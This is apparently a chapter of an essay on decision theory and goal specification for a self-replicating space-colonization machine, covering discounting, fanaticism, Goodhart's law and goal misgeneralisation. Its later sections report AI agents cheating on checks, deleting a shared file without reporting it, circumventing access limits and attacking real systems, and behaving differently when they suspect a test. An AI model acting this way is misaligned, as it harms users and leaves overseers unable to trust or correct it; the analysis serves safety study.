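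$$V(T) = k\,T^3 e^{-rT}, \qquad \frac{V'(T)}{V(T)} = \frac{3}{T} - r .$$

The term $3/T$ is the yearly growth rate of the resources, which is 1% in year 300 and 0.1% in year 3,000. Waiting is better than stopping as long as this rate is higher than the discount rate $r$, so the best time to stop is $T^* = 3/r$.

| Discount rate per year | Best time to stop | Distance reached at a tenth of light speed |
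|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 years | 30 light-years |
| 0.1% | 3,000 years | 300 light-years |
| 0.01% | 30,000 years | 3,000 light-years |

The model does not hold for the last row. The disc of the Milky Way is about 1,000 light-years thick, so a frontier 3,000 light-years out has long since passed the stars above and below. From then on, resources grow roughly as the square of time, and the best time to stop is $2/r$, or 20,000 years.

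Choosing the wrong rate can lose most of the achievable value. If 0.1% is correct and the machine uses 0.01%, it stops at 30,000 years and gets about two billionths of the value it could have had. The opposite mistake is less severe. A machine that should have used 0.01% but uses 0.1% stops after 3,000 years and gets about 1.5% of the best result, if the cube law holds throughout.

The right discount rate depends on what it represents. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, mention that a constant rate can be justified if the agent has a fixed chance of dying at each step and doesn't care about anything afterwards. A rate of 0.1% would then mean a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that the project ends, which engineers could at least try to estimate. But at the best stopping time the discount factor is $e^{-3}$ whatever the rate is, so the machine would follow a plan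 with only a 5% chance of lasting long enough to build anything. Maximising expected value allows this because the rare successes are so large.

Others might use a discount rate because they think later lives matter less. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, doubt that discounting makes sense for wellbeing, as opposed to goods with a price. They also expect an advanced civilisation to discount very little for risk, because it will have removed most threats to its survival. Both arguments are reasons to move $r$ towards zero, where the formula breaks down.

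### When every delay is an improvement

If the machine doesn't discount the future and can expand forever, stopping expansion in year $T + 1$ is always better than stopping in year $T$. But a machine that never stops builds no settlements and gets nothing. So there is no best policy, just as there is no largest number, and more computing power wouldn't help the machine find one.

The philosopher John Pollock described the same trap in 1983 with a puzzle, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), about when to drink a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves for ever. On any given evening it is better to wait until tomorrow, but someone who always waits never tastes the wine. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) adds upkeep to the problem. Its agent owns a reservoir of value that doubles at every step, and must give up a fixed amount each time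 to maintain it. If the reservoir starts at 1 unit and maintenance takes 1 unit a step, then after ten steps the agent could collect 1,024 units, having given up 10. An agent with an infinite horizon instead maintains the reservoir for ever and never collects.

This could not continue forever in the real universe, because its expansion is accelerating. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that most of the matter a civilisation might colonise will end up beyond its reach, with clusters of galaxies isolated from one another after roughly 100 billion years. So even a machine that does not discount the future has a best time to stop, but that time could be billions of years away. For the people who ordered a thriving settlement, this would hardly differ from never stopping. Designers could instead tell the machine to accept any result above a set level, but such rules have their own problems.

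A line of successors can put off a task even when no single machine does. The AI Alignment Forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* considers an endless series of agents, one of which must at some point press a button. Each agent reasons that a later one will press it, so none ever does. One reply to the post compares this to a proof by induction with no base case, since every step relies on the next. In a colonization system, each generation of probes might similarly leave building cities to its descendants.

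The same reply suggests solving this by making sure the series ends. The designers could give the first probe a counter set at 20, have each generation pass on a number one lower than its own, and require any machine that reaches zero to build. The choice of 20 would be arbitrary, and 21 might well have been better, but the cities would get built. Discounting also helps, because an action taken late enough is worth almost nothing, but the discussion under the post raises a fair objection. At 0.1% a year, a steady civilisation that dies out after 10,000 years has 99.995% of the value of one that lasts for ever, and few people would call those two futures almost equally good.

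### Plans that come undone

A machine might also fail to carry out its own best plan. Strotz (1955) argues in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that someone who picks the best plan today will generally not follow it later, even if everything turns out as expected. This inconsistency comes from discounting the future by its distance from the present, which shrinks as time passes. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but a month later they take $100 today over $110 tomorrow.

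Strotz proved that when the weight of a future event depends on how far off it is, only a constant discount rate avoids such reversals. Other patterns can look just as reasonable. Suppose designers want the machine to discount the near future at a higher rate than the distant future. They multiply the value of anything $d$ years away by $(1 + 0.001d)^{-4}$, which gives a rate of 0.4% a year for the immediate future, falling to 0.1% for events 3,000 years away. At launch, the machine calculates that it should expand for 3,000 years. When it repeats the calculation in year 500, year 3,000 is closer and so is discounted at a higher rate, and the machine now plans to stop in year 1,500. In year 750, it calculates that it should stop at once. By the weights used at launch, stopping then is worth 43% as much as the original plan.

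The machine in this example has learned nothing new and has not malfunctioned. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) explains that stopping problems behave like this in general. Unless an agent discounts the future exponentially, meaning at a constant rate, the best stopping times it calculates at different moments are usually inconsistent.

Lattimore and Hutter describe a machine that errs in the opposite direction. It can collect a single reward, which is worth 1/2 if taken now, 2/3 at the next step, then 3/4, and so on. The machine counts only rewards at the present step and the next one. It waits at first because 2/3 is more than 1/2, waits again because 3/4 is more than 2/3, and continues this way without ever collecting the reward. The reward never exceeds 1, so putting a ceiling on the goal function would not have prevented this. A machine that multiplies value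 by 0.9 for each step of delay waits twice and then takes 3/4.

The paper's general result is that a machine sticks to its plans in every environment if, and only if, the relative weights it gives to future dates stay the same as time passes. The weights can follow any pattern as long as they belong to fixed dates. Designers could therefore let the discount rate fall as the colony becomes safer, provided the machine in year 500 still uses the table of weights they drew up at launch. A fixed horizon of year 1,000 meets this condition, but a horizon that always covers the next 1,000 years does not. However, a machine with the fixed horizon has no reason in year 999 to repair an air system that will fail two years later.

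Strotz sees two options for a machine that knows its weights are inconsistent. It can bind itself in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, or it can choose the best plan among those it will actually follow later. Lattimore and Hutter model the second option as a game between the machine's present and future selves. They prove that, under their assumptions, the game always has a stable solution, but it may have several. The example with the growing reward has two, one yielding 1/2 and the other 2/3. They take the possibility of several solutions as another reason to use consistent weights from the start. They also prove that nearly consistent weights, such as those with rounding errors, lead to only small losses.

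### Endless streams of value

Without a discount rate, the machine may also have to compare infinite totals. Suppose one plan supports 10,000 people living well forever and another supports 20,000. Both totals are infinite, so the formula ranks the plans equally. One fix is to compare running totals and prefer the plan whose total eventually stays ahead. This correctly favors the second plan, but it gives no answer when the lead keeps alternating, for instance when one plan is ahead at the end of every odd century and the other at the end of every even one.

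In 1965 the economist Peter Diamond published a proof that no ranking of all endless streams of wellbeing, with one entry for each generation, can meet three requirements that each seem fair. The first is that making one generation better off and none worse off is an improvement. The second is that swapping the places of two generations makes no difference. The third is that tiny changes in wellbeing never cause a sudden jump in the ranking. Discounting at a constant rate does not treat generations equally, so it fails the second requirement.

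The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in his paper "Infinite Ethics" that if the universe is infinite in space, it may already contain infinite amounts of happiness and suffering. A settlement of 10,000 people adds a finite amount, which changes neither total. A machine that ranks actions by the total value in the universe would then have no reason to prefer a thriving colony to a dead one. Scoring only the difference the machine makes avoids this problem, but even a tiny chance of making an infinite difference would then outweigh every ordinary consideration.

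Expected utility can also fail when every possible outcome is finite. In the Pasadena game, someone tosses a coin until it first lands heads. If that happens on toss $n$, the payoff is $2^n/n$, which is a gain if $n$ is odd and a loss if $n$ is even. The chance of reaching that result is $1/2^n$, so the expected value is

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots$$

The terms add up to about 0.69 in this order, but reordering them can produce any sum, and nothing about the game makes one order correct. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson brings such cases into the debate about longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. He also offers an argument for risk aversion in moral choices.

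### Long shots, ceilings and caution

Suppose a probe has enough material for one ordinary settlement, but could instead use it all on an experiment with a one-in-a-billion chance of opening up 100 billion star systems. The expected value of the experiment is $10^{-9} \times 10^{11} = 100$ systems, compared with 1 for the settlement, so a machine that maximises the expected number of settled systems chooses the experiment. If a thousand of its successors face similar choices, they all do the same, and the chance that even one of them succeeds is about one in a million.

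Philosophers call this fanaticism, and a machine could be prone to it even if it made no calculation errors. Some philosophers accept the conclusion, partly because it follows from simple assumptions. Each trade of a likely, modest prize for a slightly less likely but far bigger one looks like an improvement, and enough of those trades lead to the experiment.

A common remedy is to cap the goal function. Suppose settling $n$ systems is worth $1 - e^{-n/1000}$, which never exceeds 1. The certain settlement is now worth about 0.001 and the experiment one billionth, so the machine builds the settlement. If the function also has a floor, every expected value is finite and well defined, which rules out both the Pasadena game and infinite totals.

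But the ceiling that prevents recklessness can make the machine much too cautious. With the same function, 5,000 systems for certain are worth 0.993, and a 99% chance of 100 billion systems is worth 0.99. The machine would turn down a near-certainty of settling a large part of the Galaxy to be sure of settling a tiny part. Raising the ceiling brings back the original problem. If the designers replace the 1,000 in the formula with 100 billion, the experiment beats the settlement by about 63 to 1. The preference switches when that number is about a billion, and there is no obvious reason to choose a number on either side of it.

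A ceiling also makes the value of one settlement depend on how many others there are. The machine would need to know how settlements around distant stars are doing, and its information might be centuries old. The floor is more worrying, because if the value of terrible outcomes levels off at −1, a machine that estimates the future is already close to −1 has little reason to prevent another catastrophe.

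Designers might instead tell the machine to ignore very small probabilities. This works for a single choice but fails when a small risk is repeated many times. Suppose the machine ignores any probability below one in a million, and each habitat it builds has a one-in-ten-million chance of a fatal fault. After ten million habitats, there is a 63% chance that at least one has killed everyone inside, even though the machine ignored the fault in every decision.

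They could also change how the machine treats risk. One type of risk-averse rule shrinks the probability of doing better than the worst case, for example by squaring it. In the earlier choice between a surface colony (value 0.9, probability 60%) and an orbital habitat (value 0.5, probability 99%), the colony's score falls from 0.54 to 0.36 × 0.9 = 0.32, while the habitat's only falls from 0.495 to 0.49, so the machine builds the habitat. It also rejects the billion-to-one experiment, because $10^{-18} \times 10^{11}$ is far less than 1. It would still run the experiment for a prize of more than $10^{18}$ systems, and the observable universe has more stars than that.

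### What would happen if the machine acted otherwise

The expected-utility formula uses the probability of each history if the machine takes action $a$. But a computer program with given inputs does exactly one thing, so to compare its options, the machine has to describe imaginary worlds in which the same program does something else with the same inputs. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue that maximising expected utility does not determine a best action until someone specifies how to construct those worlds. They examine the two standard methods and find that both can lead to very bad decisions.

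In evidential decision theory, a machine evaluates each action by what would probably be true if it learned that it had taken that action. Soares and Fallenstein show how a blackmailer could exploit this. A trading program assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the program perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real. She sends a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the program will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. Once the program receives the message, paying would mean there is no scandal, so it pays, even though the payment has no effect on whether the scandal happened.

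Causal decision theory avoids this mistake. A machine using it represents the world as a diagram of causes and effects, removes every arrow leading into its own action, sets the action to each option in turn, and predicts the outcome. In the blackmail case, the machine calculates that paying can't affect the scandal, so it refuses. However, the theory has trouble when the machine must deal with copies of itself, which is a problem here because a colonization system consists largely of copies.

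Suppose two probes with identical software reach neighbouring stars. Each wants only its own settlement to do well, and before it can hear from the other, each must decide whether to contribute metal to a shared store of spare parts. If both contribute, each gets 2. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one contributes, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs that Soares and Fallenstein use. A causal reasoner gives its twin some fixed probability $p$ of contributing. It then expects $2p$ if it contributes and $2p + 1$ if it doesn't, so it keeps its metal. The twin runs the same calculation, so each gets 1, although each would have got 2 if both had contributed.

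Many decision theorists defend this result because each probe is better off keeping its metal, whatever its twin does. Soares and Fallenstein reply that the twin can't choose differently. A world in which one copy contributes and the other doesn't is impossible, so the machine shouldn't consider it when comparing its options. The argument also applies to imperfect copies. If the other probe makes the same choice 90% of the time, the expected payoff is 1.8 for contributing and 1.2 for refusing. With these payoffs, contributing has the higher expected payoff whenever the two choices match more than 75% of the time.

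*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) builds a decision rule on this idea. The machine treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and chooses the output that would lead to the best results, wherever the function is running. Under this rule, an identical twin contributes. But nobody has yet said exactly what it means to suppose that a function gives an output it doesn't give. Soares and Fallenstein also ask whether a machine counts as a copy if it runs the same procedure in another programming language, or does the same thing only 98% of the time. After a few centuries of repairs and upgrades, it would be unclear whether most of a colonization system's successors count as copies.

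Soares and Fallenstein find that a machine that reasons causally would fix its own decision rule in time for only some problems. If it can change itself before someone copies it, it can see that both copies will inherit the change, so it rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy. If it gets the chance only after the copying, it sees the two machines as separate, concludes that changing itself won't affect the other, and leaves its rule alone. The designers of a probe that will copy itself many times should therefore settle its decision rule before the first copy exists.

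If every copy has the same impartial goal, such as maximizing the total number of thriving settlements, there is no Prisoner's Dilemma, because all the copies rank outcomes the same way. They can still do harm by making identical choices. Ten probes with the same star map might all choose the same star, making nine of the journeys redundant. If each instead picked one of ten stars at random, they would reach about 6.5 different stars on average. Using serial numbers to assign each probe a different star would let them reach all ten.

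Gambles need more care because many probes may fail for the same reason. If a thousand probes all choose the surface over orbit and their failures are independent, about 600 should succeed. If all the failures come from one flaw in the shared design, there is a 40% chance that every colony dies. The expected value is the same in both cases, and a probe that considers only its own planet would calculate the same odds. A cautious designer would therefore want the machine to treat the choice as one decision for the whole fleet.

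### Build now, or wait for a colder universe

Even with a decision rule, the best plan can depend on a point of physics that experts dispute. Sandberg and colleagues start from Landauer's principle that erasing one bit of information takes at least $kT\ln 2$ of energy, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. Erasing errors takes less energy in a colder universe. The background radiation in space is now at about 3 kelvin, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will level off near $10^{-30}$ kelvin. If a civilisation cares about the total amount of computation, perhaps because it consists of digital minds, a joule saved until then could power up to $10^{30}$ times as much of it. On these figures, the mass of the Earth would eventually support more computation than the observable universe could today.

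The best plan would then be to expand quickly, secure raw materials, and lie dormant until the universe cools, which Sandberg and colleagues call aestivation. They suggest this could explain why astronomers see no aliens. They note that because the background temperature eventually stops falling, such a civilisation would avoid the trap of waiting for ever, which they call the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge".

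Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the argument misapplies the physics. Erasing errors means moving disorder out of the computer. The original proposal assumes that this disorder must go into the background radiation, but today's universe has many other places to put it. Wherever two bodies differ in temperature, a civilisation can run an engine between them and erase bits until the difference is gone. Each bit of order used up erases one bit of error, whatever the temperature of the background radiation.

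Bennett and colleagues therefore conclude that, until a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such temperature difference, it gains nothing by waiting. They also find another reason to expand in the meantime, because even inert matter can enclose some of the radiation and so create a new temperature difference later, as the sky outside cools. Their own model is simple too, and they say it is unclear whether a more realistic treatment of the far future would leave any reason to wait. In April 2019 the editors of *Where are the aliens?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Sandberg, added a note that the new paper strongly disputed his theory.

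A goal function that rewards computation therefore leads to a dormant machine on one account and a busy one on the other. The discount rate could decide between them regardless of the physics. Over 1.4 trillion years, a constant rate of one part in 20 billion a year cancels a gain of $10^{30}$. Sandberg and colleagues answer that a civilisation able to pause itself would experience the wait as an instant, so it should discount only the time it experiences. That addresses discounting due to impatience, but a rival or an accident could still destroy the civilisation while it sleeps.

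If the machine neither discounts future value nor puts a ceiling on total value, it will go dormant even if it gives Sandberg and colleagues only a 1% chance of being right. One per cent of $10^{30}$ is still $10^{28}$ times what it could achieve by using its resources now. By the same calculation, sparing even a small share of its metal for the people already living at the target would be a mistake.

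## Why mistakes stay hidden until the system is in use

Before launching the example mission, its designers would test the machine, perhaps by having it run sealed habitats in Antarctica and on the Moon for several decades with volunteers inside. These trials would reveal leaking valves and crops that fail in low gravity. They could still miss a wrong goal, because good behaviour in a trial is evidence that the machine has the right goal only if a machine with a different goal would have behaved differently. The evidence on this comes from theorems about simplified agents and experiments on present AI systems.

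### Two goals that agree in every trial

Suppose the designers want a thriving settlement, but the machine's goal is a high number of living residents. In the trial habitats the two go together, because people who are hungry, ill or frightened die sooner, have fewer children, or leave. The machine therefore supplies good food, clean air and medical care, just as it would if its goal were for the residents to thrive.

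Bayes' rule shows how little further trials may help:

$$\frac{P(\text{thriving}\mid\text{trials})}{P(\text{headcount}\mid\text{trials})}=\frac{P(\text{thriving})}{P(\text{headcount})}\times\left(\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right)^{n}$$

The left side gives the odds, after $n$ independent trials, that the machine pursues thriving rather than headcount. $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the chances that a machine pursuing thriving and a machine pursuing headcount, respectively, pass a trial. If the headcount machine would fail one trial in a hundred and the thriving machine would fail none, then 1,000 passed trials multiply the odds by about 23,000. If both machines would behave identically, $p_1/p_2$ is 1, and 1,000 passed trials don't change the odds.

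The two goals favor different outcomes once the machine can redesign the residents. At the target it raises the first generation itself, and it may be able to alter their genes. It could produce small, placid people who eat little and don't mind crowding. The first draft of the goal function defines thriving as the number of residents times their average wellbeing. By that measure, 10,000 ordinary residents with a wellbeing of 0.8 score 8,000, while a million redesigned residents with a wellbeing of 0.001 score 1,000. The redesign multiplies the headcount by 100 but cuts the true score to an eighth. The machine never had this option in the trials, because the volunteers were already adults and no ethics committee would have approved redesigning people.

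Testing can bound a system's failure rate only for conditions like those tested. After 3,000 independent runs without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate under such conditions is below about 0.1%. NASA's Remote Agent had about 3,000 runs on the ground, and a new bug still appeared in space.

### Goodhart's law

Headcount is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers care about. Proxies tend to fail under pressure. This tendency is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975, and it is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) mention universities that reject their best-qualified applicants to look selective, and a program for a boat-racing game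 that circles endlessly to collect bonus items instead of following the course.

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four forms of Goodhart's law, the mildest of which they called regressional. If a machine simulates 1,000 habitat designs and builds the one with the highest score, it selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors in the simulation. When the errors vary as much as the true quality does and both follow a bell curve, the winner is on average only half as far above an ordinary design as its score suggests.

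In the extremal form, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range of conditions but not outside it, as happens with the redesigned residents. In the causal form, the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. If the happiest trial habitats held a lot of concerts, a machine that targeted concerts might make residents attend one every evening without making them any happier. The adversarial form requires other people with their own aims. Once settlers learn that the machine allots metal by population, a district may register nonexistent children to get more metal.

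Trials near home can catch some of these mistakes. Designers can measure how much their simulations overestimate the winning designs, and vary the number of concerts to see whether people become happier. Extremal failures are much harder to find because they occur outside the range the trials covered.

### When a goal leaves something out

A goal can do harm even if everything in it is right. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The machine's proxy covers only $J < L$ of them. Because resources are limited, at some point the machine can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The machine keeps changing the world to maximize the proxy.

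One example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the wellbeing of the community, but they include only the first two in the proxy. The same mathematics applies to a settlement whose designers care about population, industrial output, freedom and friendship, but include only population and output in the goal. In a numerical example, the true value is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Population and output start at 1 each, freedom and friendship start at 7 each, and none can fall below 0. The machine then raises population and output together.

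| Population and output, each | Freedom and friendship, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Until the proxy reaches 10, everything the machine does improves the settlement. If a trial had ended there, the designers would have had every reason to trust the goal. After the proxy passes 10, it rises another 4.1 while the true value falls by 5.9, leaving the settlement worse off than when it began.

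The general theorem allows greater losses than the example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a machine optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy will eventually drive the true value below any chosen level if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. This is typically true when each further unit of an attribute is worth less or requires giving up more of the others. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. In the table, freedom and friendship cannot fall below 0, which limits the damage.

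A colonization system would probably meet the first condition. Metal and energy around any one star are limited, and few people would give up all their friendships for more factories. Expansion brings in new resources, but spending them on things the system's goal omits wouldn't advance that goal. Whether the system meets the second condition depends on what it can do to people. If the worst it can do is kill everyone, the loss has a limit. But if its goal is measured by population, keeping people alive would advance that goal, and their wellbeing could fall far below zero and stay there.

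Two other assumptions are easier to question. The model assumes that more of every attribute is better, which many people would deny about population. It also assumes that the machine raises the proxy as far as it can. A machine that stopped at a proxy value of 10 would have left the settlement at its best, but the designers could have chosen 10 only by luck or by already knowing the true value.

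Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that people can keep a machine's work beneficial by regularly replacing the proxy with one built from the attributes that currently matter most, provided the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react. Suppose population and output in the table each rise by half a unit a year. The settlement is then at its best in year 8 and worse than at the start soon after year 12. Supervisors at the settlement would have years to step in before then. If they were 10 light-years away, their reply to the machine's first report could not arrive before year 20.

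### Why almost any proxy can mislead

Skalse and colleagues ask a stricter question, which is whether improving a proxy could ever make things worse. They compare policies, meaning complete rules for choosing actions. A policy $\pi$ has an expected total score $J_1(\pi)$ under one goal and $J_2(\pi)$ under another. The two goals are "hackable" if some pair of policies satisfies

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

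If no such pair exists, a machine can raise its proxy score as far as it likes without lowering the true score.

Some simple proxies pass this test. Suppose a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the owner mentions only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy passes, because any set of clean rooms it ranks above another is at least as good by the owner's true values. If the owner mentions only the attic, the proxy fails, because the robot will choose a clean attic over a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Roughly, an owner can leave details out as long as all of them together matter no more than any single thing the owner did mention. Designers of a settlement will leave out hundreds of details, so they can hardly count on meeting this condition.

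That robot either cleans a room or doesn't, so its policies involve no chance. Skalse and colleagues prove that once policies can involve chance, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true goal does or gives every policy the same score. Suppose a large town is truly worth 10, a small outpost 4 and no settlement 0, while the proxy gives them 10, 6 and 0. The order is the same, so a machine choosing among these three certain outcomes cannot go wrong. Now add a plan with an even chance of the town or nothing, which scores 5 on both the true goal and the proxy. That is better than the outpost by the true goal but worse by the proxy. Skalse and colleagues also show in a corollary that considering only policies that score almost as well as possible doesn't avoid the problem.

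More hopefully, they also prove that for any finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, at least one unhackable proxy exists that neither copies the true goal's ranking exactly nor gives every policy the same score. It may not be a simplification, which only blurs some of the true goal's distinctions, because useful simplifications exist only under further conditions. Unfortunately, they construct the proxy by adjusting the true goal, and designers who could do that would not need a proxy.

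The theorems assume a world with finitely many states and actions, and a score that depends only on the current state and action. A colonization system fits these assumptions poorly because it keeps building things that nobody listed in advance, and its designers may care about the whole history of what happens. The proofs therefore don't carry over directly. That is little reassurance, though, because a richer world offers more policies on which two goals might disagree.

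A better reason for doubt is that the definition is so strict. It counts the disagreement over the outpost, which loses one unit of value, as much as a disagreement over the survival of everyone at the target. Skalse and colleagues concede that it may be too strict, and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking in practice.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to the designers' worry. It defines a proxy as a goal that correlates with the true one in the situations that some base policy produces. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition, such a proxy is hackable if the policy that scores best on it does worse on the true goal than the base policy. Headcount is hackable by this definition too. Suppose the base policy is the machine's conduct in the trial habitats, scaled up to 10,000 residents.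 Headcount correlates almost perfectly with thriving under that policy, but the policy that maximises headcount scores 1,000 on thriving, compared with 8,000 for the base policy.

Performance can also worsen suddenly. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the true score rose with the proxy during training, then collapsed while the proxy kept climbing. They also cite Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect proxies by hand for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

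### The right reward and the wrong lesson

A machine can end up with the wrong goal even if its designers write down the right one. Current AI systems acquire much of their behaviour through training, which adjusts a program to earn more reward. If two goals earn the same reward throughout training, the program may learn either. If it then stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal its trainers did not intend, researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

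In one of the best-known demonstrations, from 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The program was rewarded for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the program still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

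In another of their games, the program had to collect keys to open chests, and it was rewarded only for opening chests. It trained on levels where keys were scarce, so collecting every key made sense. On levels with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need. A colonization system that learned to stockpile metal in trials where metal was scarce could likewise keep stockpiling metal it doesn't need around a star where metal is plentiful.

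These programs were tiny by present standards, and the researchers knew which feature to change. The designers of the example mission would have to guess which features that stayed the same in every trial would be different at the target. Gravity is an obvious one. It is easier to overlook that every trial had adults from Earth present and somebody nearby who could switch the machine off.

### Cheating in current AI systems

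AI systems in 2026 take instructions in ordinary language and work on their own for hours, and many still exploit gaps between the task they are given and the check on their work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests from the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often 20 models cheat at ordinary tasks. Each model faces 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Two other Google models were in between, Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%.

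In one scenario, someone asked an agent to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. The agent met the request by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and it finished without reporting the deletion.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar behaviour outside tests designed to catch it, and groups the cases into four categories. Its model Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. But in several cases the model treated a limit as an obstacle to the task, and a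 Founder with the same habit would encounter limits across an entire planet.

More serious incidents involved AI models whose instructions were wrong about their environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside computer systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the setup and connected it to the real internet. Researchers later edited one record to make it clearer that the setting was real. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

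Such incidents are rare, since a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. But they can stay hidden for months. One of the four took place in January 2026 on Anthropic's own computers. The company had complete records, but it identified the incident only after it found a set of transcripts in August that its first search had missed.

In a separate test, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately provided an internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation and found that the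 model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the exercise. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5.

Testing machines one at a time may also miss how they behave in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, including kinds of agents that rarely cheated alone. Even after an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

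The habit also carried over to new problems. When agents could not see their teammates' work, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Vaid then arranged agents in networks of 256, where 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A colonization system would consist of many machines exchanging designs and results, so certifying that one probe behaves well would reveal little about how a fleet would behave.

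Learning to cheat on small tasks can also lead to worse behavior. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* reports on a November 2025 Anthropic paper about an experimental model trained on real coding tasks. After the model learned to exploit flaws in those tasks, it began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do this.

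### Tests that the machine can recognise

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that, judging by AISI's pre-release tests, several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. These tests become less informative if a model can recognise them, because its good behaviour may then show only how it acts when it suspects it is being tested.

It is unclear how much suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, which used tools for reading a model's internal states. The auditors' system linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better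 or worse, or by how much. A model that suspects a test could be more careful, or it could be more reckless if it decides that nothing in the test is real, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's exercise.

Mistakes are harder to find in a colonization system because its designers need to know what the machine will do when nobody can stop it. They could stop it during a trial on the Moon, and a capable machine would presumably work that out. If its goal were to maximize the number of colonists, it would then have good reason to run a pleasant habitat during the trial, since an unpleasant one would get the launch cancelled. The designers could try to fool it with a simulated voyage and planet, but they would have to simulate an entire solar system well enough to withstand the close examination the machine is built to perform. A trial that put the machine beyond their control would amount to a launch.

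### Understanding what people meant

Many of these failures look too stupid for a machine able to settle a planet, which would surely know that "thriving" did not mean a million tiny, placid people in a warehouse. This is a reasonable objection to the older stories about literal-minded machines, and recent results lend it some support. The seven lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's test all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) also reports that the two companies' newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

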